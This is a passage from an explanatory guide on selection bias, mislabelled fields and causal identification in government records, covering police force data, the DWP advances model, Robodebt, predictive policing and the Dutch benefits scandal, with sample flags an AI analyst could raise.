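For officers on the street, Knox and colleagues have the better argument, because the same unrecorded suspicion affects both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force. The condition is more plausible for a prosecutor who decides from documents that the analyst can also read, although a biased officer may have written them. Gaebler and colleagues make a fair point about the fourth assumption, which the corrected New York figures depend on.

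Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask. An official who wants to know how much force Black civilians suffer because of their race needs to include the stops that happened only because of race, while an official reviewing prosecutors may not need to. An AI system should establish which question the official is asking before deciding whether the file is enough to answer it.

### Estimating the missing people from differences between officers

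*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) presents a way to estimate, without cameras, who is missing from arrest records. The more readily an officer makes arrests, the fewer people that officer leaves out of the records, so the people whom the most active officers arrest should resemble the full set of people whom any officer would arrest.

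Goncalves and colleagues used records from Chicago for 2012–2015 and Seattle for 2019–2022, covering 134,361 arrests and about 2.2 million shifts by just under 5,000 officers. The shift records matter because they include shifts with no arrests. The researchers estimated how many arrests each officer makes per shift, compared with colleagues on similar assignments. Black civilians made up 56% of all arrestees but only about 49% of those arrested by the most active 1% of officers, so officers who arrest more selectively tend to arrest a higher proportion of Black civilians.

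The correction has the same form as before, and the racial mix supplies the share of extra arrests:

ρ = 1 − (Black share of potential arrestees ÷ non-Black share) × (non-Black share of actual arrestees ÷ Black share)

In the worked example, half of the people officers encountered and five-sevenths of those they stopped were Black, so the formula gives the correct value, ρ = 1 − 1 × 0.4 = 60%. For Chicago and Seattle, ρ is about 24%. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black civilians, and the rate for Black arrestees was 0.55 percentage points higher. Adding 24% of 2.3 points to that gap gives 1.1 points, twice the gap in the recorded data.

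The method assumes that officers on the same assignment come across the same potential arrests, and that the most active officer would arrest anyone whom another officer would arrest. Together, these assumptions limit how much the racial mix of arrests can differ between officers. For example, an officer who makes 99% as many arrests as the most active officer must have almost the same racial mix among them. The data passed a statistical test of these limits, but the test is lenient because any racial mix would pass for an officer who makes less than about half as many arrests as the most active one. By the paper's figures, the average officer arrests only about one in nine of the people the most active officer would.

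Other ways of identifying the most active officers give corrected gaps of about 0.8 to 1.6 points, all larger than the gap in the file. The estimates leave out force that did not accompany an arrest, which was 38% of incidents in Chicago and 20% in Seattle. They also describe a racial gap, which is not necessarily the effect of race. About 70% of the gap remains among people of the same sex, age band and type of offence, which Goncalves and colleagues take to suggest an important role for discrimination.

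The correction doesn't always uncover a hidden bias. Goncalves and colleagues also adjusted Fryer's results on police shootings in Houston, where Black civilians had appeared less likely to be shot. They assumed that selection in Houston was proportionally similar to selection in Chicago and Seattle. The gap shrank, but only one of the six estimates changed sign, and that estimate was tiny.

### Fraud that nobody has looked for

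A benefits office has a record of every request for money, but it learns whether a request was fraudulent only if somebody checks. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests from younger claimants and 10,000 from older ones, and 2% in each group are fraudulent. Staff check 2,000 requests from the younger group and 500 from the older, picked at random within each, and find 40 and 10 frauds. A model that counts every unchecked request as honest will estimate that younger claimants are four times as likely to commit fraud. If the office uses the model to choose what to check next, it will check even more young people and find still more fraud among them. Predictive policing can create the same feedback loop.

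Training only on checked requests would avoid the mistake here because staff chose which requests to check at random. But offices usually check requests that look suspicious, so the checked requests are not representative of the rest.

The remedy is to check some requests at random, whatever the model predicts. Suppose an office receives 100,000 requests and its model rates 5,000 as high-risk. Staff check all 5,000 and find 1,000 frauds. They also check a random 1,000 of the other 95,000 and find 10. This suggests that the model missed about 950 frauds and catches roughly half the total. The estimate is rough, since another random sample could easily have turned up five frauds or eighteen. It would become more precise only if staff checked more of the low-risk requests.

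Police forces would find this much harder. A benefits office can sample from its list of requests, but nobody has a list of police encounters, and stopping random people in the street would be a serious intrusion.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses random checks of this kind. Its public record *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model, trained on the outcomes of past requests for advances, that estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. An advance is an early, repayable sum for someone waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. Staff review the high-risk requests and decide whether to pay. DWP withholds its description of the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how the model treats past requests that nobody checked.

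Staff also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. They see no risk ratings and do not know whether the model selected a case. This should stop them from refusing a request merely because the model rated it high-risk. The random sample also lets the department look for fraud that the model missed.

DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) states that staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in high-risk requests as in a random sample. The department describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, so the ratio could not exceed 2. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results, so that the sample represents all requests.

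The ratio is good evidence that the model does better than chance at picking out requests that staff will refuse. But the assessment doesn't give the two rates behind it. They could be 29% and 10%, or 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, staff would approve 97 of every 100 requests that the model marked as high-risk.

A large enough random sample would also show how much fraud there is. But DWP's most senior official told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure this, and that "we cannot give precise statistics". According to his letter (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*), DWP instead infers fraud in advances from its wider statistics. Its estimate for 2024–25 is between £0m and £60m, out of £0.8 billion paid in advances, so the share lost could be between 0% and 7.5%.

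That range cannot support strong claims about what the model achieved. DWP's fairness assessment credits the model with having "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem". Schofield gives a range of £20m to £85m for 2021–22, which overlaps with the later one, so the two ranges don't rule out an increase. An earlier estimate by the National Audit Office, of £100m to £150m over 18 months, used a narrower definition of fraud. The model directly saved less than £5m in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Schofield argues that better controls prevented much more fraud indirectly. They may have, but a fall in the estimates could also have other causes.

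### What the fairness assessment could test

DWP compared how often the model refers requests from different groups, and how often staff then refuse the referred requests. A figure of 2 means a group's requests are referred, or refused, twice as often as the comparison group's.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral by the model | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
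| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 covers only 0.1% of the requests, so it means little. The result for people aged 55–65 is more worrying because the model refers them almost three times as often as people aged 35–44, yet staff refuse far fewer of those referrals. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for some ages and promised to retrain it, partly to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

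The department treats a result as good when both figures point in the same direction. Couples meet that standard because both of their figures are below 1. But the model refers couples nearly as often as single claimants, and the share of referrals that staff refuse is only a quarter as large for couples. That looks like the problem the department acknowledged for older claimants.

Staff refuse about the same share of referred requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals. This does not by itself justify referring non-UK nationals more than twice as often, because it describes only the requests that the model picked out. A fair comparison would also need the rate of fraud among low-risk requests from each group. The random checks could supply it, but the assessment does not break them down by nationality. The assessment also counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse the request,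 so if staff are harsher on foreign claimants, the model will look more accurate than it is. Whatever the reason, requests from non-UK nationals are more than twice as likely to be referred and then approved, which typically delays them by one day.

Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP could test. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about the others, and DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the group responds. Too few of the people whom the model rated high-risk had responded. The 70% threshold is sensible, because people who answer may differ from those who don't. But the department had no measurements for race, sex or disability to support its conclusion that there are "minimal concerns of discrimination". Trendall quotes Amnesty International's charge that DWP may have built systems that are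 "untestable for discrimination".

Trendall also reported that DWP would describe the retraining in an effectiveness assessment. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September.

### A new test on existing claims

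The department is now trying AI on claims already in payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), from 19 November, describes a test in which a model identifies Universal Credit claims for review and staff make all the decisions. In early October, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply is compatible with the test, since a review is not a fraud investigation, but it gave no figures on the models' referrals or their outcomes.

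The same reply makes another before-and-after comparison when it presents a fall in benefit fraud from 3.0% to 2.2% as proof of strong controls. To test whether the new model selects claims well, DWP would need to review a random sample of claims alongside the model's choices, without telling reviewers which are which. If DWP publishes only the share of the model's choices that turn out to be wrong, nobody will know what the model missed.

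### Flags for the two kinds of file

An AI system that receives the police file from the worked example, with no record of the grounds for each stop, can report the two rates and add:

"I can't tell from this file whether your officers treat Black and white civilians equally, because it leaves out everyone they chose not to stop. Some of the Black civilians in it might not have been stopped if they had been white, and including them lowers the 15%. If officers met both groups in otherwise similar situations, and more than a quarter of the Black civilians they stopped would not have been stopped if white, then officers used more force on Black civilians because of their race. To estimate that share, I would need a count of encounters by race, or arrest and shift records for individual officers."

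For the benefits file, suppose an official asks whether the advances model is right to refer non-UK nationals more often. If the file includes enough random checks, with nationality recorded, the system should use them to estimate the rate of refusals in each group, while noting that a refusal is not proof of fraud. Without them, it should reply:

"Staff refuse about the same share of referred requests from both groups. But I have no results for the requests that the model rated low-risk, so I can't tell whether the higher referral rate reflects more fraud. I would need the outcomes of your random checks, broken down by nationality, and some way to confirm that staff apply the same standard to everyone."

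## Measurement: when a field records something other than the fact

Even if a benefits file left nobody out, an analyst would be wrong to take "refused" to mean "fraudulent", because staff can refuse an honest request.

A field can differ from the facts in several ways. An agency may calculate a value from an assumption instead of measuring it, as Australia did with benefit claimants' fortnightly incomes. A count may depend on the agency's own activity, so that recorded crime rises when police officers record more of it. A label such as "fraud" may serve as a proxy for an outcome that nobody observed.

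### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, holds totals that employers report, often for a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared the two by dividing the totals evenly across fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, explains the method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

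Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 across the year as A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so the claimant seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though the claimant owes nothing.

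The annual total in this example is correct. If the employer had given the dates of the job, averaging would have put A$2,000 in each of the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year instead. People also tend to claim when they are earning little, so a yearly average usually overstates what they earned while claiming.

Very few claimants had the steady income that the method assumed. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when they earned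 at least A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

The department invited claimants to explain the discrepancy, and it used the average if they did not. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact. Many of the debts went back years, so letters went to old addresses. The department's website had also told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some claimants went online and confirmed the annual figure because it was right, without any warning that the system would average it and raise a debt.

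Officials also had a poor basis for expecting large savings. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three years. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money, so they were a bad guide to the cases staff had passed over.

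The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*. That judgment approved A$475 million in further compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion and reports that some victims died by suicide. The A$1.763 billion measures debts that had no legal basis, but some of these people may have owed part of the money. Averaged incomes cannot show how much.

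The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the Commission's report was released. According to the summary of an earlier judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), ministers and senior officials should have known that many claimants do not earn a constant income. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

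The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. The other misled the Ombudsman, who concluded in 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. An AI system that relied on the Cabinet submission to learn how the department calculated debts would have missed the problem too.

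Robodebt applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data, but its output could mislead a model that does. Suppose an official used the debt records to ask whether casual work makes people under-report their income. Averaging creates many more false debts for people with irregular earnings than for people with steady ones, so casual workers would appear to under-report more even if everyone had reported all their income.

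### Recorded crime in England and Wales

The number of crimes in police files depends on how many crimes happen, but also on what share of them the police learn about and what share of those they record.

In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them, including 33% of violent ones. The UK Statistics Authority had already withdrawn the official quality mark from the figures that January. Forces then improved their recording, and in the year to March 2015 recorded violence against the person rose by 23% and recorded sexual offences by 37%. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of people about crimes they experienced, whether or not they told the police, found no significant change in violence. The Office for National Statistics attributed the rise in recorded violence to changes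 in recording.

The inspectorate's estimate makes this plausible. If forces record 67 of every 100 violent crimes that people report, and later record 82, the recorded total rises by 22% with no extra violence. If they record all 100, it rises by 49%.

Suppose a force had launched a scheme to prevent violence in April 2014. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the scheme had increased violence. Comparing the force with its neighbours would help only if they had all improved their recording by the same proportion at the same time. There was little reason to expect that, because some forces had much more to improve than others.

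The survey has gaps too. It interviews people in ordinary households, so it misses homeless people. It cannot count murders, and it has too few respondents to track rare crimes such as stabbings, for which hospital and death records are probably a better guide.

### Patrols that generate their own data

Police also find more crime where they look for it. This matters for predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen so that officers can patrol there.

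Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly poor, non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have led police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups.

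They also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those extra crimes went back into the data. The algorithm assigned a higher and higher probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already picked. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation illustrates the feedback loop but doesn't measure how strong it is in a real city.

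*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and the urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district.

1. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.
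3. The next morning the officer draws from the new mixture.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B, and the urn starts half and half. At first B supplies 52.4% of the new balls, which is its true share of crime. But once B's share of the urn reaches 52.4%, the officer goes there more often, and B supplies 54.8% of the new balls. When its share of the urn reaches 54.8%, it supplies 57.1%. In the long run almost all patrols go to B. If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, the mixture settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and early luck, so it can't show that the rates are equal.

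By a rough calculation, many billions of crimes would have to enter the urn before B drew 90% of the patrols. B would reach that share sooner if the difference in crime rates were larger or if the software discarded old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, removing an average of 1% of the balls each round. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first area, although its share of crime would have justified only 57% of them.

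Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police about a burglary whether or not patrols are nearby. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols, close to its 47.6% share of crime. The loop is a much greater danger for drug offences, because police mostly discover those themselves.

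Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. Two districts with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of crimes to the data. In simulations, filtering PredPol's input this way brought its forecasts close to the true proportions, though they remained noisy. The correction needs a record of where officers patrolled and which crimes they discovered themselves. It also assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both places.

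### What happened when police used the software

Defenders of predictive policing object that vendors do not usually forecast drug arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, tested a version of the algorithm that used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The news site The Markup (2021) describes PredPol's founders as the researchers behind the Los Angeles work.

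Officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst picked them on the others. Black and Latino people made up similar shares of arrests on both kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analyst's, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in both sets of boxes in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analyst's.

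This is decent evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed than analysts' choices did. It does not show whether the analysts' choices were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves out stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop, because the algorithm's days and the analyst's days alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both.

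HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers critics of the Oakland study by arguing that the feedback loop does not depend on the study's estimates of drug use. If police find extra crime where the software sends them, even data that started out representative will become unrepresentative. That is right, but the critics are also right that the size of the problem depends on which crimes are included in the data. Brantingham and colleagues accept that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

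The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined the accuracy of predictions from the same company, by then called Geolitica. Its reporters, Sankin and Mattu, checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. They included only predictions for places that officers had not visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime, as The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains.

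Most small areas have no burglary on most days, so even a good forecast would usually be wrong, and a success rate below half a percent doesn't by itself show that the software is bad. A fairer test would compare the software's boxes with boxes picked at random or by an analyst. According to its developers, the algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as analysts did in Los Angeles. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better at preventing it.

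Attention has since moved from places to people. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that use profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, though the ban does not generally cover forecasts about places. In the United States, Border Patrol uses systems that measure unusual behaviour rather than crime. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a programme, first reported in 2025, that scans number-plate data and marks vehicles as "suspicious" based on their travel patterns. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, 404 Media found in September 2026 that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull drivers over.

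### What counted as fraud in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit during the 2000s and 2010s. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to pick out applications for staff to check. The model learned from past applications that the authority had classed as correct or incorrect, and an incorrect application might contain an honest mistake rather than fraud.

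One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. Staff had also marked many parents' debts with "intent or gross negligence", often without good evidence of either, and this kept the parents from getting an ordinary payment plan. An analyst who used that mark as a record of fraud would have treated staff accusations as proven fraud.

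Rotterdam had a similar problem with a model that ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The training data came from 12,707 past investigations, and the city's label did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person. In 2021 Rotterdam's court of audit warned that inputs such as language could lead to biased results, and the city stopped using the model that year. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an analysis of the model and its training data in 2023.

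A model can predict such a label perfectly and still be wrong about fraud. Suppose 2% of claimants commit fraud, whether or not they are fluent in Dutch, but 3% of fluent claimants and 8% of the others make an honest mistake on the form. If no one does both, the city's files will label 5% of fluent claimants and 10% of the others as fraudulent. A model trained on these files will rate claimants who aren't fluent as twice as risky. Those ratings would be useful to an official deciding who needs help with the form, but not to one deciding where to send fraud investigators.

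Testing the model against more of the same files would not reveal the mistake, because the test would use the same label. A causal study using that label could also go wrong. If Dutch lessons halved the honest mistakes in the second group, recorded fraud there would fall from 10% to 6%, and the city might conclude that the lessons had reduced fraud when actual fraud had not changed. Allegheny County stopped predicting re-referral for a similar reason.

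### When errors cancel and when they don't

Some errors do less damage. Suppose clerks at the job office record the wrong outcome for one person in ten, at random. In world A, where the programme raised the share in work from 40% to 60%, the files would show 42% and 58%, so the apparent effect would shrink from 20 points to 16. If the programme had no effect and 40% of each group found work, the files would show 42% for both, and the analyst would correctly find no difference.

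An error that affects one group more than another can create a difference in the data where none exists. Suppose again that 40% of each group found work, but the office counts a third of the jobless participants as employed because they are on its subsidised placements. The files now show 60% of participants as employed, and 40% of everyone else. Better crime recording in 2014 had the same kind of effect on comparisons over time.

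Even random errors in a field can create a false effect if the analyst uses that field to remove confounding. In world B, where the programme did nothing, comparing claimants with the same motivation correctly gave an effect of zero. If the office had recorded motivation wrongly for one person in ten, participants would have seemed to do 8.6 points better than non-participants at each recorded level of motivation. A model should therefore check what the analyst is using a field for before treating errors in it as harmless.

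### Documents and flags

A model can sometimes detect the problem from the data alone. Real casual earnings rarely come in 26 identical amounts, and a jump in recorded violence on the date a new counting rule takes effect is suspicious. Usually, though, the model needs documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies record the assumptions and data sources behind such measures, document every step of data matching, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. These records would help an AI system as much as a human auditor, provided they describe what the agency actually did.

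| Field | Information the model needs | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly income | The formula, the period each employer's total covers, and payslips for some claimants | "Your department calculated these incomes by dividing annual totals by 26. I can't tell from them what anyone earned while on benefit, or whether anyone was overpaid. I would need pay by fortnight." |
| Recorded crime | Dates of changes to recording rules, audits of recording, patrol logs, and whether the public or an officer first reported each crime | "Recorded violence rose after your force changed its recording practice. I can't separate that change from the effect of your scheme without audits from before and after, or an independent measure such as a survey." |
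| Fraud | The definition of the label, who applied it and on what evidence, and the results of appeals | "In this file, 'fraud' includes honest mistakes. I can estimate how often staff found a breach of the rules, but not how often people cheated. I would need a separate record of intent." |

If the agency can check a sample, the model should do more than flag the problem. With payslips for 500 randomly chosen claimants, it could compare each person's averaged and actual income and estimate how often averaging creates a false debt. That would help the official judge whether the method was fit to use, though it would not show what any claimant outside the sample owed.

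## Deciding whether the records can answer

Once an analyst knows how an agency made its records, deciding whether they can answer a causal question is partly mechanical. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes a procedure that takes a precise question, a causal graph, and a description of the data, including how people came to be in them. It produces either a formula for calculating the effect from the records or a finding that no such formula exists. If none exists, the analyst may still be able to calculate a range for the effect.

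"Did the job programme work?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the 1,000 claimants who took part or to all 2,000. Suppose the official wants to compare sending everyone with sending no one. P(work | join) is the share in work among those who joined, which is 60%. P(work | do(join)) is the share who would find work if the office put every claimant through the programme. In the graph, "do" deletes every arrow into joining, because motivation no longer affects who takes part. The effect is P(work | do(join)) minus P(work | do(not join)).

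### Back-door adjustment

An analyst in world B, where motivated claimants volunteered, doesn't know that the programme is useless, so the graph needs an arrow for its possible effect:

joining → work

joining ← motivation → work

The upper line is the effect. The lower line is a back-door path, so called because it enters "joining" through an arrow that points into it. Analysts use the back-door criterion, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to choose which columns to adjust for. These columns must block every path between the intervention and the outcome that remains after we delete the arrows leaving the intervention.

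Adjusting for a variable usually blocks the paths that run through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to. A collider blocks the path by default, and adjusting for it or for anything it causes can open the path. Birthweight was a collider in the example of smoking in pregnancy, because both smoking and serious illness lower it.

If a set of columns *z* meets the criterion, the adjustment formula is

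P(work | do(join)) = Σ P(work | join, *z*) × P(*z*)

where the sum runs over the values of *z*. Half of all claimants in world B are motivated, so the formula gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5 with the programme. It gives the same without it, and the effect is zero.

Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss estimating the effect of a college degree on earnings. The analyst should adjust for family background but not for occupation, which is a collider because both a degree and unrecorded advantages that also raise pay help people get white-collar jobs. White-collar workers without a degree are therefore likely to have more of those advantages, so comparing them with graduates in similar jobs is misleading. In a larger graph from the same paper, adjusting for any of 11 different sets of columns would work, but adding one particular column to any of them would bias the estimate. A program can list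 the valid sets once it has the graph.

The formula also requires both participants and non-participants at every level of motivation, so a child-protection department that investigated every family of a certain kind can't use it.

### When motivation is not on file

If nobody recorded motivation, no column in the job office's files can block the back-door path. The effect may still be identifiable if the files record how the programme produces it.

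Suppose the course helps people only by giving them a certificate. 75% of participants hold one, as do 25% of non-participants, who earned theirs elsewhere. Among participants, 65% of certificate holders and 45% of the others find work. Among non-participants, the figures are 55% and 35%. Overall, 60% of participants and 40% of non-participants again find work. In both groups, certificate holders are 20 points more likely to find work, and joining raises the chance of holding a certificate by 50 points. The effect of the programme is therefore 50% of 20 points, or 10 points. The other 10 points of the gap are the participants' head start.

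This is front-door adjustment. It requires that the course helps people only through the certificate. It also requires that unrecorded factors affecting joining or work, such as motivation, affect who gets a certificate only by affecting who joins. Motivated people who join probably pass more often, so few real courses would qualify.

*Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) gives an algorithm that covers both kinds of adjustment and every other case that a graph of this type allows. The algorithm discards variables that have no causal path to the outcome, then sorts the rest into groups linked by hidden common causes. It works through each group separately and combines the results into a formula. It stops if it reaches a hedge, a structure in which hidden common causes link the intervention to variables it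 affects, and no calculation can separate the intervention's effect from the influence of those hidden causes. The smallest hedge has an arrow from intervention to outcome and a hidden common cause of both, as in the job programme when the records have no motivation column. In the certificate example, the algorithm succeeds because joining the programme and getting the certificate have no hidden common cause.

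The algorithm is complete, so when it fails, no other method could succeed with the same data and assumptions. For every hedge, there are two models that share the graph and produce identical data but have different effects, like worlds A and B. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, corrected a corollary about hedges in the original work, but the algorithm is still correct. An AI system can run it as a program instead of trying to reason out the answer.

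A stronger assumption can sometimes make a failed question answerable. Suppose the office had sent invitations to a random half of the claimants, and that 60% of those invited joined and 52% found work, compared with 40% and 48% of the rest. For every 100 letters, 20 more people joined and four more found work. If the letters affected work only through joining, and discouraged nobody from joining, then the programme raised employment by 20 percentage points among the people who joined because of the letter. That result need not apply to anyone else.

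### Naming the missing information

A program can also help work out which missing information a flag should name. The algorithm in *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a graph in which the effect is not identifiable. It finds each place in the graph where one more measurement would make the effect identifiable, either at a hidden common cause or at a step between intervention and outcome. For the job programme, it would point to motivation and something like the certificate.

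They tested more than 469 million unidentifiable cases, covering graphs with two to six variables. One extra measurement was enough to identify the effect in 92% of cases with three variables and 55% of cases with six. In 31% of the six-variable cases, only a measurement along the causal route would help, while in 9% only measuring a common cause would. An AI that always asks for more confounders would therefore miss many solutions. These percentages give every graph equal weight, but agencies' questions are not a random draw from all possible graphs. The method also assumes that the new column captures the whole hidden cause or route, which a crude rating of motivation would not do.

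### Adding missing files to the graph

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, represent missing files with an extra node, *S*, which equals 1 for people whose files reached the analyst and 0 for everyone else. Everything that influenced whether a file survived has an arrow into *S*. The formula may then use only the surviving files and any totals available for the whole population.

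Suppose the job office drew lots, then kept all the files of older claimants but only a random third of those of claimants under 25, who make up half the total. The programme raises employment by 30 points among the young and 10 among the old, or 20 overall. Only a quarter of the surviving files belong to young people, so they show a gap of 15 points. An analyst who knows the original age mix can correct this by weighting each age group by its share of all claimants:

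P(work | do(join)) = Σ P(work | join, *z*, *S* = 1) × P(*z*)

Here *z* is age. The correction works because, within each age group, the surviving files are typical of the rest.

The records alone can no longer answer the question if finding work itself affects whether a file survives. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a training study in which people with higher incomes are more willing to report them. They prove that no number of files and no statistical technique will recover the true rate without outside data or further assumptions.

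The office that deleted its dropouts' files has a similar problem, since the data contain no dropouts from which to estimate how the others fared. But if the analyst knows that the office filled 1,500 places by lottery, they can calculate a range for the effect. Of the 1,000 participants still on file, 600 found work. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 500 did too, so the employment rate among all 1,500 was between 40% and 73%. The rate among those who lost the lottery was 40%, so the effect is between zero and 33 percentage points.

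### Proxies for an unrecorded cause

Agencies often record proxies for a confounder instead of the confounder itself. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) show in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* that analysts can sometimes use two suitable proxies to adjust for the confounder.

Suppose the files in world B show which claimants sent more than ten job applications in the month before the programme, and that 57.5% of participants did, compared with 32.5% of non-participants. Among claimants with the same application record, participants and non-participants would still differ in employment by about 16 points, because applications are an imperfect sign of motivation. The analyst needs to know how much more likely a 25-point difference in applications implies participants were to find work without the programme.

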